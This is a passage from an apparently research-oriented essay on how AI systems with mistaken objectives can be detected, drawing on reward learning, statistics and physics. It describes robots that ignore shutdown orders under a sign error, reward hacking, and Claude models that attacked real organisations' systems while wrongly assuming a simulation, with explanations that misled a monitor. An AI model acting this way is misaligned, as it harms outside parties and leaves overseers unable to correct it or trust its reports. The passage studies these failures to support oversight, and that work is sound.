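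Several researchers have followed this approach. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built models that allow for particular biases, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and infer those biases together with the person's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that people decide rationally by giving positive weights to a set of values. This rules out reversed goals, since nobody in the model can want less of a value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. It discards any reward under which someone would exceed their limit, and a finite number of people can be enough to rule out all badly wrong rewards. None of this work contradicts the theorem, because the researchers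 supply the limits and weights instead of inferring them from behaviour.

Deciding whose assumptions to use may be difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are probably enough to infer that someone running from a fire wants to escape, but they help less with someone who works 80 hours a week, whom one observer may call ambitious and another compulsive.

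Another reply is that ambiguity matters only when it affects a decision. This is a good answer to potential shaping in a fixed environment, but not to the theorem, because the best dish to choose for someone in the cake example depends on which explanation is true. A machine that only had to imitate people could ignore the problem, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour. But it would also choose cake for the weak-willed person, and so couldn't help her do what she would prefer.

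Asking her would provide very useful evidence, but speech is a kind of behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it. An anti-rational person who hates cake might also say that she loves it. To learn from what people say, a machine has to make the reasonable assumption that they usually mean it and know their own minds.

The theorem concerns only what people do, so it does not cover evidence from inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be even stronger. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Her call fits both goals, although they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program,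 someone could read the code to see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below one half.

Brain research could in principle do the same for people, and it might also reveal more than their preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers what people prefer but not the basic experiences of reward from which those preferences developed, so it can't explain why people value something.

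This reply gets around the theorem but needs its own assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading Alice's code helps only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no named variables. Researchers might identify a signal for wanting by finding one that rises when people choose or praise something, but this assumes that people choose and praise what they want.

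## How a wrong objective can be detected

A system with a wrong objective interprets new evidence through that objective. For example, if a self-driving car can represent passengers only as wanting speed, it will treat a passenger's detour through a park as an error, because its model cannot represent liking trees. Comparing the available objectives only with one another will not reveal the problem, though the car or its makers may still detect it in other ways.

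### Why updating is not enough

Suppose that a program watches tosses of a fair coin, but its hypothesis space contains only two values for the chance of heads, 0.3 and 0.8. It starts with equal confidence in both and updates by Bayes' rule. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.3 are:

(0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ × 0.2⁵⁰) = (0.21/0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000

The program now gives a false hypothesis a probability close to 1. More tosses make this worse, since each further pair of a head and a tail multiplies its odds by 1.31.

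If the true value is among the hypotheses, the program's confidence concentrates on it as data accumulate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens when it is not. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the confidence then concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.087 for the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.3 and 0.223 for 0.8, so a program with only these two hypotheses becomes confident in 0.3.

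Berk also showed that the program's beliefs need not settle. If it allows only 0.3 and 0.7, the two are equally far from the truth, and the odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3) to the power of heads minus tails. A lead of ten heads gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7, and a lead of ten tails gives the same odds for 0.3. Over a long series the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the program keeps moving from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other. When a program acts on a false belief, its actions also affect which data it receives. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies such learners and notes that their actions sometimes never settle either.

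Checking 0.3 against the data easily exposes the error. If the chance of heads were 0.3, 100 tosses would produce 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. The observed 50 heads are 4.4 standard deviations above that average, and a result at least this high would occur about once in 45,000 series. The odds of 800,000 to 1 compare 0.3 only with 0.8, so they don't show whether 0.3 fits the data. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends such checks for statistical models generally. The statistician simulates data from the fitted model, compares them with the real data, and expands the model where they differ.

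A Bayesian could reply that updating would have worked if the program had included a catch-all hypothesis, "some other bias", under which every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. That gives 50 heads a probability of 1/101, about 760 times the probability under 0.3. Even if the program had given the catch-all a prior probability of only 1 per cent, the catch-all would now be favoured over 0.3 by about 15 to 1. The reply is correct, but someone has to include the catch-all beforehand and decide what it predicts.

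Checks of fit don't solve Duhem's problem, since the surplus of heads might come from the coin or from a careless record-keeper. They also detect only the kinds of misfit that someone thought to measure. If heads and tails alternated perfectly, a program that assumed a fair coin would pass a check on the number of heads but fail one on the number of switches between heads and tails, which would be 99 instead of about 50.

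### Robots that lower their confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built something like the catch-all hypothesis into a robot arm. People teach the arm household tasks by guiding it with their hands. The designers list features that a person might care about, such as how close a cup stays to the table and how far it stays from a laptop, and the robot infers how much weight the person gives to each. The designers model people as Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−β × cost), and the robot estimates β together with the weights instead of using a fixed value. A β near zero means that the person's choices look random when judged by the listed features alone.

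Suppose that there are three paths and two possible goals, with these costs:

| Path | Cost if she cares about the table | Cost if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

She guides the arm along path C to keep hot coffee away from her body, a goal that is not on the robot's list. With β fixed at 2, path C has a probability of 1.6 per cent if she cares about the table and 0.2 per cent if she cares about the laptop. The robot therefore infers, at odds of about 7 to 1, that she cares about the table, much as the coin program settled on 0.3. The result changes if β can also be 0, which gives each path a probability of one third. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations of goal and β, it ends up assigning a 97 per cent probability to β = 0 and nearly equal probabilities to the table and the laptop.

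The robot's next step should depend on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, ignore the input and carry on, or plan with its combined beliefs about goals and β. When β is near zero, the last option amounts to keeping its earlier beliefs.

In a test of the method, 12 people moved a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they were protecting the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every goal.

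Brief pushes during a task require a faster calculation. The robot compares the force u that a person applied with u*, the smallest force that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and estimates:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can apply force, and λ measures how much she is assumed to dislike effort. Suppose the only listed feature is height above the table. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways gives a difference of 10 − 9 = 1 in the brackets, while a push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 25 − 9 = 16, so the estimate of β is 16 times lower. The robot changes its weights less after the second push, because most of that push seems to have been for something other than height.

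Another 12 people corrected either the height or the tilt of a cup, and in half the tasks the robot had no feature for the property being corrected. In those tasks, the new method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target than a method with a fixed β. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. This is unsurprising, since a low β limits what the robot wrongly learns from a correction but does not help it learn what the person wanted.

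The method failed when a missing feature was correlated with a listed one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from people's bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that people were protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more goals, because some goal will then fit almost any single input. A robot would need many varied inputs to detect that no goal fits them all.

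A single action may reveal little about a person's goal, even when the right goal is among those the robot considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. If someone chooses tea, she may want only tea or be equally happy with coffee. A robot that starts undecided between these two goals, and assumes that she never makes mistakes, can become no more than two-thirds confident that she wants only tea. Observing more of her choices would help, provided that she chooses at random when she has no preference.

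Ignoring unexplained input is the riskiest of the three responses. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to modify itself might drop concepts such as consent or fairness because they added nothing to its reward. People's corrections about consent would then look to the agent like noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical and not based on observing systems in use, but an agent that discarded whatever it could not explain would discard the corrections it most needed. Asking for clarification at least alerts someone to the problem.

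### Treating a written reward as evidence

Robots can be similarly cautious about a hand-written reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) begin with a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes the reward with only grass and dirt in mind, so it does not penalise lava. If the robot later comes across lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

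Their method needs the written reward, a model of the environment for which Alice wrote it, a set of possible true rewards with starting probabilities, and an assumption about how well she designs. The robot first works out how it would behave in Alice's environment if it followed the written reward. Let φ be the average features of that behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. If w stands for the weights in the true reward, the method assumes that the probability of Alice choosing this written reward, out of all those she could have written, is proportional to:

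e^(β w·φ)

Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind, and β measures how reliably she does so. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w. Since Alice's environment contains no lava, every weight for lava explains her choice of reward equally well, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start and does not conclude that she is indifferent to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards that she could have written.

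The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose that entering lava has a reward of −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and that crossing it saves three steps, each with a reward of −1. Crossing therefore gains 3 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. The worst case for crossing is −10 + 3 = −7, so the robot goes round.

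In simulated tests, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, it headed for a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot had no direct indicator of lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward used these measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

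A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Its choice can depend on which option is the zero point. Suppose option A is better than option B by 4 under one plausible reward and worse by 1 under another. If the designers set B to zero, the worst case for A is −1, so the robot chooses B. If they set A to zero, the worst case for B is −4, so it chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using average behaviour in training as the zero point, but they expect the right zero point to vary with the situation.

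"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its method can't be expected to work unless the set of possible rewards includes a good approximation to the true one, and that it assumes designers make errors in a simple pattern. A more basic limitation is that the written reward must work in the environment the designer wrote it for. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon earned the most points in the same game the designers were using. A robot that treated the whole game as the intended environment would take circling as evidence of what the designers wanted. The method can therefore reveal which situations a designer overlooked, but not that the reward failed in a situation the designer was supposed to have considered.

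### When the reward signal itself is faulty

Sometimes the designer has the right aim, but the signal that reaches the system is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They distinguish the true reward of each state from the observed reward, which a "corruption function" may have altered. Their framework also covers reward hacking, since a badly chosen reward has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

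If every kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't do well in every case. For any pattern of true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another world where each reward r is replaced with 1 − r and some corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The robot will therefore behave the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two worlds will add up to 1 at every step. This is the idea behind the theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann applied to human preferences, that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half the maximum. Either the shower or baking cakes might be worthless, and the robot has no evidence that favours one possibility over the other.

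Everitt and colleagues show that a robot may still choose badly even if it knows that most reward signals are sound and treats each observed reward only as evidence. Suppose that five rooms show rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and that the robot knows at most two of these signals are wrong. It will normally settle in the room that shows 1. But the true reward may be 0.2 in that room and 1 in the room that shows 0.2. The robot then gets 0.8 less than it could at every step, and nothing it sees will ever correct the mistake, because it learns about each room only from inside that room.

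Their remedy, which they call decoupled feedback, is to let the robot learn about states other than its current one. It might watch a person choose between rooms, read stories about good and bad outcomes, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation. Suppose that the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and that at most one of them distorts the feedback the robot receives there. With ordinary feedback, the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Either observation could be wrong, so both places may be worth 0, both may be worth 1, or only the shower may be worth 1. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives reports about both places wherever it is. If the reports received in the kitchen match those received in the shower, they must be correct, because otherwise both places would have to be distorting them.

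If the reports differ, the robot needs a report from a third place to check them. In general, if at most q places are faulty, reports from more than 2q places guarantee that the majority is right. A single place that the designers have made safe, such as the laboratory, is also enough if the robot can learn about every other place there. In either case, the robot can learn the true reward, and its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

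This result holds only if the errors depend on where the robot is, not on what the reports describe. If the person who evaluates its work always prefers a tidy-looking kitchen to a clean one, the reports will agree everywhere and still be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased evaluations and irrational demonstrations probably call for different assumptions. They also suggest limiting the damage by choosing at random among many options with high observed rewards, instead of always taking the highest. If 100 options look good and 5 are corrupt, a random choice has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. Choosing at random doesn't detect a wrong objective, but it prevents the robot from seeking the state where the signal is most inflated.

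### Obedience under a wrong model of human values

People often correct a system by giving it an order, and a system that learns values has to decide whether to obey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses orders as evidence about what the person wants and then does what seems best for her. The second robot can do better if its model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, but only by disobeying some orders.

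The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues varied how many of the relevant features the robot knew about. With features missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained as much as possible from its independence. They recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

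Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Suppose a robot rates three taxis only on speed and comfort, with scores of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). No weighting of speed and comfort makes the middle taxi the single best choice. If a person orders it, she has either made a mistake or cares about something else, such as the driver. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys every order during a trial period, here the first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that estimates the weights from orders alone, without starting beliefs about them, should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well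 when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers errors that this check would miss. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad action as the same action. The person chooses the good one every time. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore her instructions permanently.

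An error in the program can also make orders irrelevant. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and the value of a risky one depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows:

correct program: 2 − 52θ

program with a sign error: 2 + 52θ

The robot can learn θ from the human's orders, which matters under the correct formula because the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With the sign error, the robot values the action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever she says. If the error has a probability of 10 per cent, disaster follows in 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Everything else can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to follow it, because the robot values shutting down at 0.

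If the designers build in the shutdown command so that the robot must follow it, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This raises the expected value to 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situations where the command works will do so. Designers might try to remove this incentive by giving the robot, on shutdown, as much reward as it expected to get by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

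Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module and a reason for the robot to keep it. This seems right for a last resort. The module relies on far fewer assumptions being true than a complete model of human values does, although people still have to notice that they should use it.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the problem was difficult to notice. Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems while attempting security exercises. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The false assumption was about their surroundings rather than directly about their objective, but it affected whether they should have pursued the objective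 at all, since an attack that is harmless in a simulation can hurt real people outside it.

One internal research model spent considerable effort testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was reaching a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would look the same as the original, so almost any observation would fit this hypothesis. The model eventually realised its mistake and stopped the attack, but when Anthropic reran the episode, it continued in most of the reruns.

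Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. So the outputs contained evidence that the system was real, and the context had affected how the model interpreted it. Anthropic also edited the record to make the evidence clearer. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that a sincere mistake about its surroundings does not fully explain the behaviour, which Anthropic describes as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

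Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better evidence about the assumption did help in this case.

The models' explanations also misled the people and programs checking them. In July, Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. One automated monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

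Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in an actual simulation. In one exercise Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the test can't show whether they would have recognised a real target. The comparison with fresh copies is more informative because, like decoupled feedback, it gives a second reading of the same evidence from outside the situation that may have distorted the first. But the copies would share any bias the model acquired in training.

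## Whether the checks share the system's assumptions

A check can depend on the same mistaken assumption it is supposed to catch. The philosopher Allan Franklin gave the example of someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the test assumes part of its own conclusion. In *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (2025), Doboszewski and Elder point out that calibrating the mercury thermometer against a different kind avoids this circularity. Comparing it with a second mercury thermometer would reveal a cracked tube but not a false assumption about mercury, because both thermometers depend on that assumption.

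### Testing relativity with methods that rely on it

Two black holes orbiting each other lose energy as gravitational waves, spiral inwards, collide and settle into a single black hole. The American LIGO detectors first recorded such waves in September 2015. Like Michelson and Morley's apparatus, they use light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, and the changes in length are only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Because noise dominates the data, physicists use general relativity to calculate the waveforms that different mergers should produce, and search the data for them. They infer the black holes' masses and spins from the waveforms that fit best.

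A second kind of search provides an independent check on the first. It looks for bursts of power that reach at least two detectors together, without using relativistic waveforms, and it also found the 2015 signal, though with less confidence. Physicists have no such check on the masses and spins they infer. If relativity were slightly wrong about colliding black holes, they might get an excellent fit with the wrong masses without noticing. Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius imagined a change to the theory that would make a fast-spinning black hole produce nearly the same waves as a slower one. Physicists who relied on relativity would then wrongly conclude that fast-spinning black holes are rare.

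Physicists use two tests to look for failures of this kind. In the residuals test, they subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and check whether the remainder looks like ordinary detector noise. In the other, they estimate the masses and spins from the early part of the signal, use relativity to predict the final black hole's properties, and compare the prediction with an estimate from the late part.

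A made-up example with two readings shows how the tests differ. Suppose a theory predicts an early reading of m and a late reading of 2m for a black hole of mass m. The true mass is 10, but the late reading is 10 per cent higher than predicted, so the readings are 10 and 22. The best overall fit is m = 10.8, which leaves residuals of −0.8 and 0.4. If the noise is about 1, the residuals test will miss the problem. The early reading alone gives a mass of 10 and the late one gives 11, so comparing them would reveal a conflict if there were less noise, even though each estimate assumes the theory. But if both readings were 10 per cent too high, at 11 and 22, every method would give a mass of 11 and both tests would miss the error.

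Relativity has passed both tests so far. In *GWTC-4.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) examined 91 events and found remainders consistent with noise. On average, the early and late parts of the signals gave the same final mass to within about 7 per cent. A mismatch alone would not have refuted relativity, because the comparison also depends on other assumptions, such as the shape of the orbit. In *A study of the Inspiral-Merger-Ringdown Consistency Test with gravitational-wave signals*, Shaikh, Bhat and Kapadia (2024) simulated black holes on elongated orbits and found that the two parts agreed when the waveforms allowed for the elongation.

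### Five strategies and their counterparts in machine learning

Doboszewski and Elder describe five strategies for scientists whose methods depend on the theory in question. Developers could use a version of each to examine a dataset or a reward.

*Independent evidence* comes from a method that does not use the doubtful assumption. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, estimated the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87 in three ways and got matching results. All three relied on the same library of relativistic simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Astronomers can also estimate the mass without those simulations, from the motions of stars and gas near the black hole. Laboratory results provided independent evidence for checking the hospital software that used cost to indicate medical need. A developer could check the boat-racing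 program by recording its finishing position, which played no part in the reward.

*Weakening* means repeating an analysis under different assumptions and widening the error bars to cover all the results. The telescope team produced images of M87 with several methods, then blurred them to the most conservative resolution. A developer could likewise train on several plausible labels and report the range of results. Obermeyer and colleagues tried three labels, and the Black share of the high-risk group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent depending on the label.

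Scientists who use *explicit rivals* calculate what an alternative predicts and compare it with the data. For M87, the alternatives included wormholes and boson stars, which are hypothetical dense objects without a point of no return. A developer could similarly write a second reward, such as one for finishing the race quickly, and search for behaviour that scores well on one reward and badly on the other. That search could have found the circling boat, but only if someone had thought of the second reward.

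*Generic effects* are signs that many rival hypotheses would share. For example, if the object left by a merger had a surface, that surface might reflect gravitational waves and produce echoes, whatever the object was made of. Physicists have looked for echoes and found none. Many kinds of reward hacking would cause a sudden jump in the score, so a developer can watch for jumps without knowing which kind to expect. If labels are much harder to predict at one hospital than at the others, there may be a problem with that hospital's records. Checks of model fit also work this way.

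The remaining strategy is to add *parameters*, adjustable numbers that equal zero if the theory is right, and see whether the data favour other values. A developer could do the same with a reward model r by collecting new comparisons and fitting:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b) + δ(x(a) − x(b)))))

Here x is the length of an answer in words, and δ is zero if r already gives length the right weight. Suppose r gives two answers the same score, but one is 100 words longer and people prefer the shorter one 60 per cent of the time. Then 100δ = −ln 1.5, so δ is about −0.004, which means the reward model scores long answers too highly.

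The added parameters still have to be the right ones. Chua and Vallisneri (2020) warn in *On parametric tests of relativity with false degrees of freedom* that nobody knows how well such tests would detect theories whose waveforms no one has calculated. Similarly, a length term will not necessarily reveal that a reward model favours flattery.

To estimate the masses and spins in a single black hole merger, physicists can use only the last three strategies. One signal is all the evidence they will ever have, and weakening the assumptions enough would make the estimate too vague to be useful. Developers usually have more options, since they can change the environment, retrain the system or ask different people.

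### Evidence that only a rival theory reveals

Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists should develop rivals even to a theory that has passed every test, because some of the evidence against it may be impossible to recognise without those rivals. His main example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope in 1827. According to the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, nothing can keep drawing work from the heat of water at a uniform temperature, but the jiggling particles do this on a minute scale.

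To show this directly, someone would have had to measure the work done on one particle and the heat that the water lost. Feyerabend thought this impossible, partly because any thermometer would fluctuate by as much as the effect. The refutation came through a rival theory, in which heat is the random motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein derived from it that a particle's average squared displacement in one direction after time t is:

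⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

The diffusion coefficient D depends on the temperature, the liquid and the size of the particle. The typical displacement should double when the particle is watched for four times as long, and Jean Perrin could check this with a microscope. Physicists now treat the second law of thermodynamics as a statistical law that allows small fluctuations.

The argument does not apply to all contrary evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and people can see that a burning boat is racing badly without a rival reward. The argument applies better to the hospital software, whose predictions did not look wrong until researchers compared cost with a rival measure of need.

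### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, which helps only if the two fail on different cases. Suppose that two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, they would both accept 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, that share would rise to about 2.5 per cent, and the models' agreement would make these false claims look safe.

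Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs among 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, against 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when their companies and designs differed. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people with nothing in common would agree more often than chance.

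Mistakes in the answer key could also make models look wrong on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this for questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. About 5.5 per cent of the reference answers looked doubtful, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent.

Shared errors distort the results when a model acts as judge. Suppose a judge marks another model's 100 answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 questions and the other model on 70, including 65 on which both are right. Both are wrong on 15, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these, the judge marks nine wrong answers as correct. Added to the 65 answers both got right, these give the model a score of 74 instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated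 models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. To measure similarity, they compared how often two models agreed, c, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, e:

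(c − e) / (1 − e)

The similarity score is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because capable judges resemble accurate models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

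Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimated that human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the human votes came from the same pool whose majority defined the right answer. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the models were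 equivalent to only about 2.7 judges.

Correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if the models were independent. With these figures, all three might fail on the same quarter of the questions and exactly one on each of the rest. Or exactly two might fail on each of three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so that all three never fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, when their pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The estimate is uncertain with so few cases, but no vote among the models could have chosen a right answer to those 17 problems.

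Choosing a checker from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The checker's accuracy mattered more than its family.

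Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they can't be distinguished from two models that are right without an answer key. Comparing early and late gravitational waves has a similar limit, because it reveals contradictions but can't detect a consistent mistake.

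### Human concepts in the study of a model's inner workings

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. This does not necessarily avoid the problem of shared errors, even though a model may hold information internally that it does not express. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, probes of the models' internal states reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted, from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, so the gain came from greater accuracy, not independence.

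Researchers also bring their own concepts. To train a probe for truth, they label examples as true or false, so the probe can only classify examples as one or the other. With other methods, they use no labels and look for features, which are recurring patterns of activity that seem to stand for something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to propose before they could find them (*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers must decide what mathematical form a feature takes, which of the many candidates to examine, and what to call them. They often name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This practice favours features that match a familiar word.

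Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research depends on the conjecture that people can understand how successful networks generalise. If this is only partly true, researchers may mistake the part they can understand for the whole. A stricter standard of success would help, because an explanation can predict the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the activity in the model's layers.

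Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, of which 700 mention a deadline. If researchers name it "deadlines" and dismiss the other 300 as noise, they repeat the mistake of Arthur Worthington, who set aside his drawings of ragged splashes. They would have better grounds for claiming that the feature represents something unexpected if their alternative description were better than "deadlines" at predicting which new passages activate it, and if changing the feature altered the model's behaviour as they had predicted. They should make both predictions beforehand, because it is easy to invent an explanation for the 300 exceptions afterwards. Schut and colleagues came fairly close to this standard in their work on AlphaZero, because they tested each pattern on another copy of the program before showing it to grandmasters.

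### Whether AI narrows the range of scientific research

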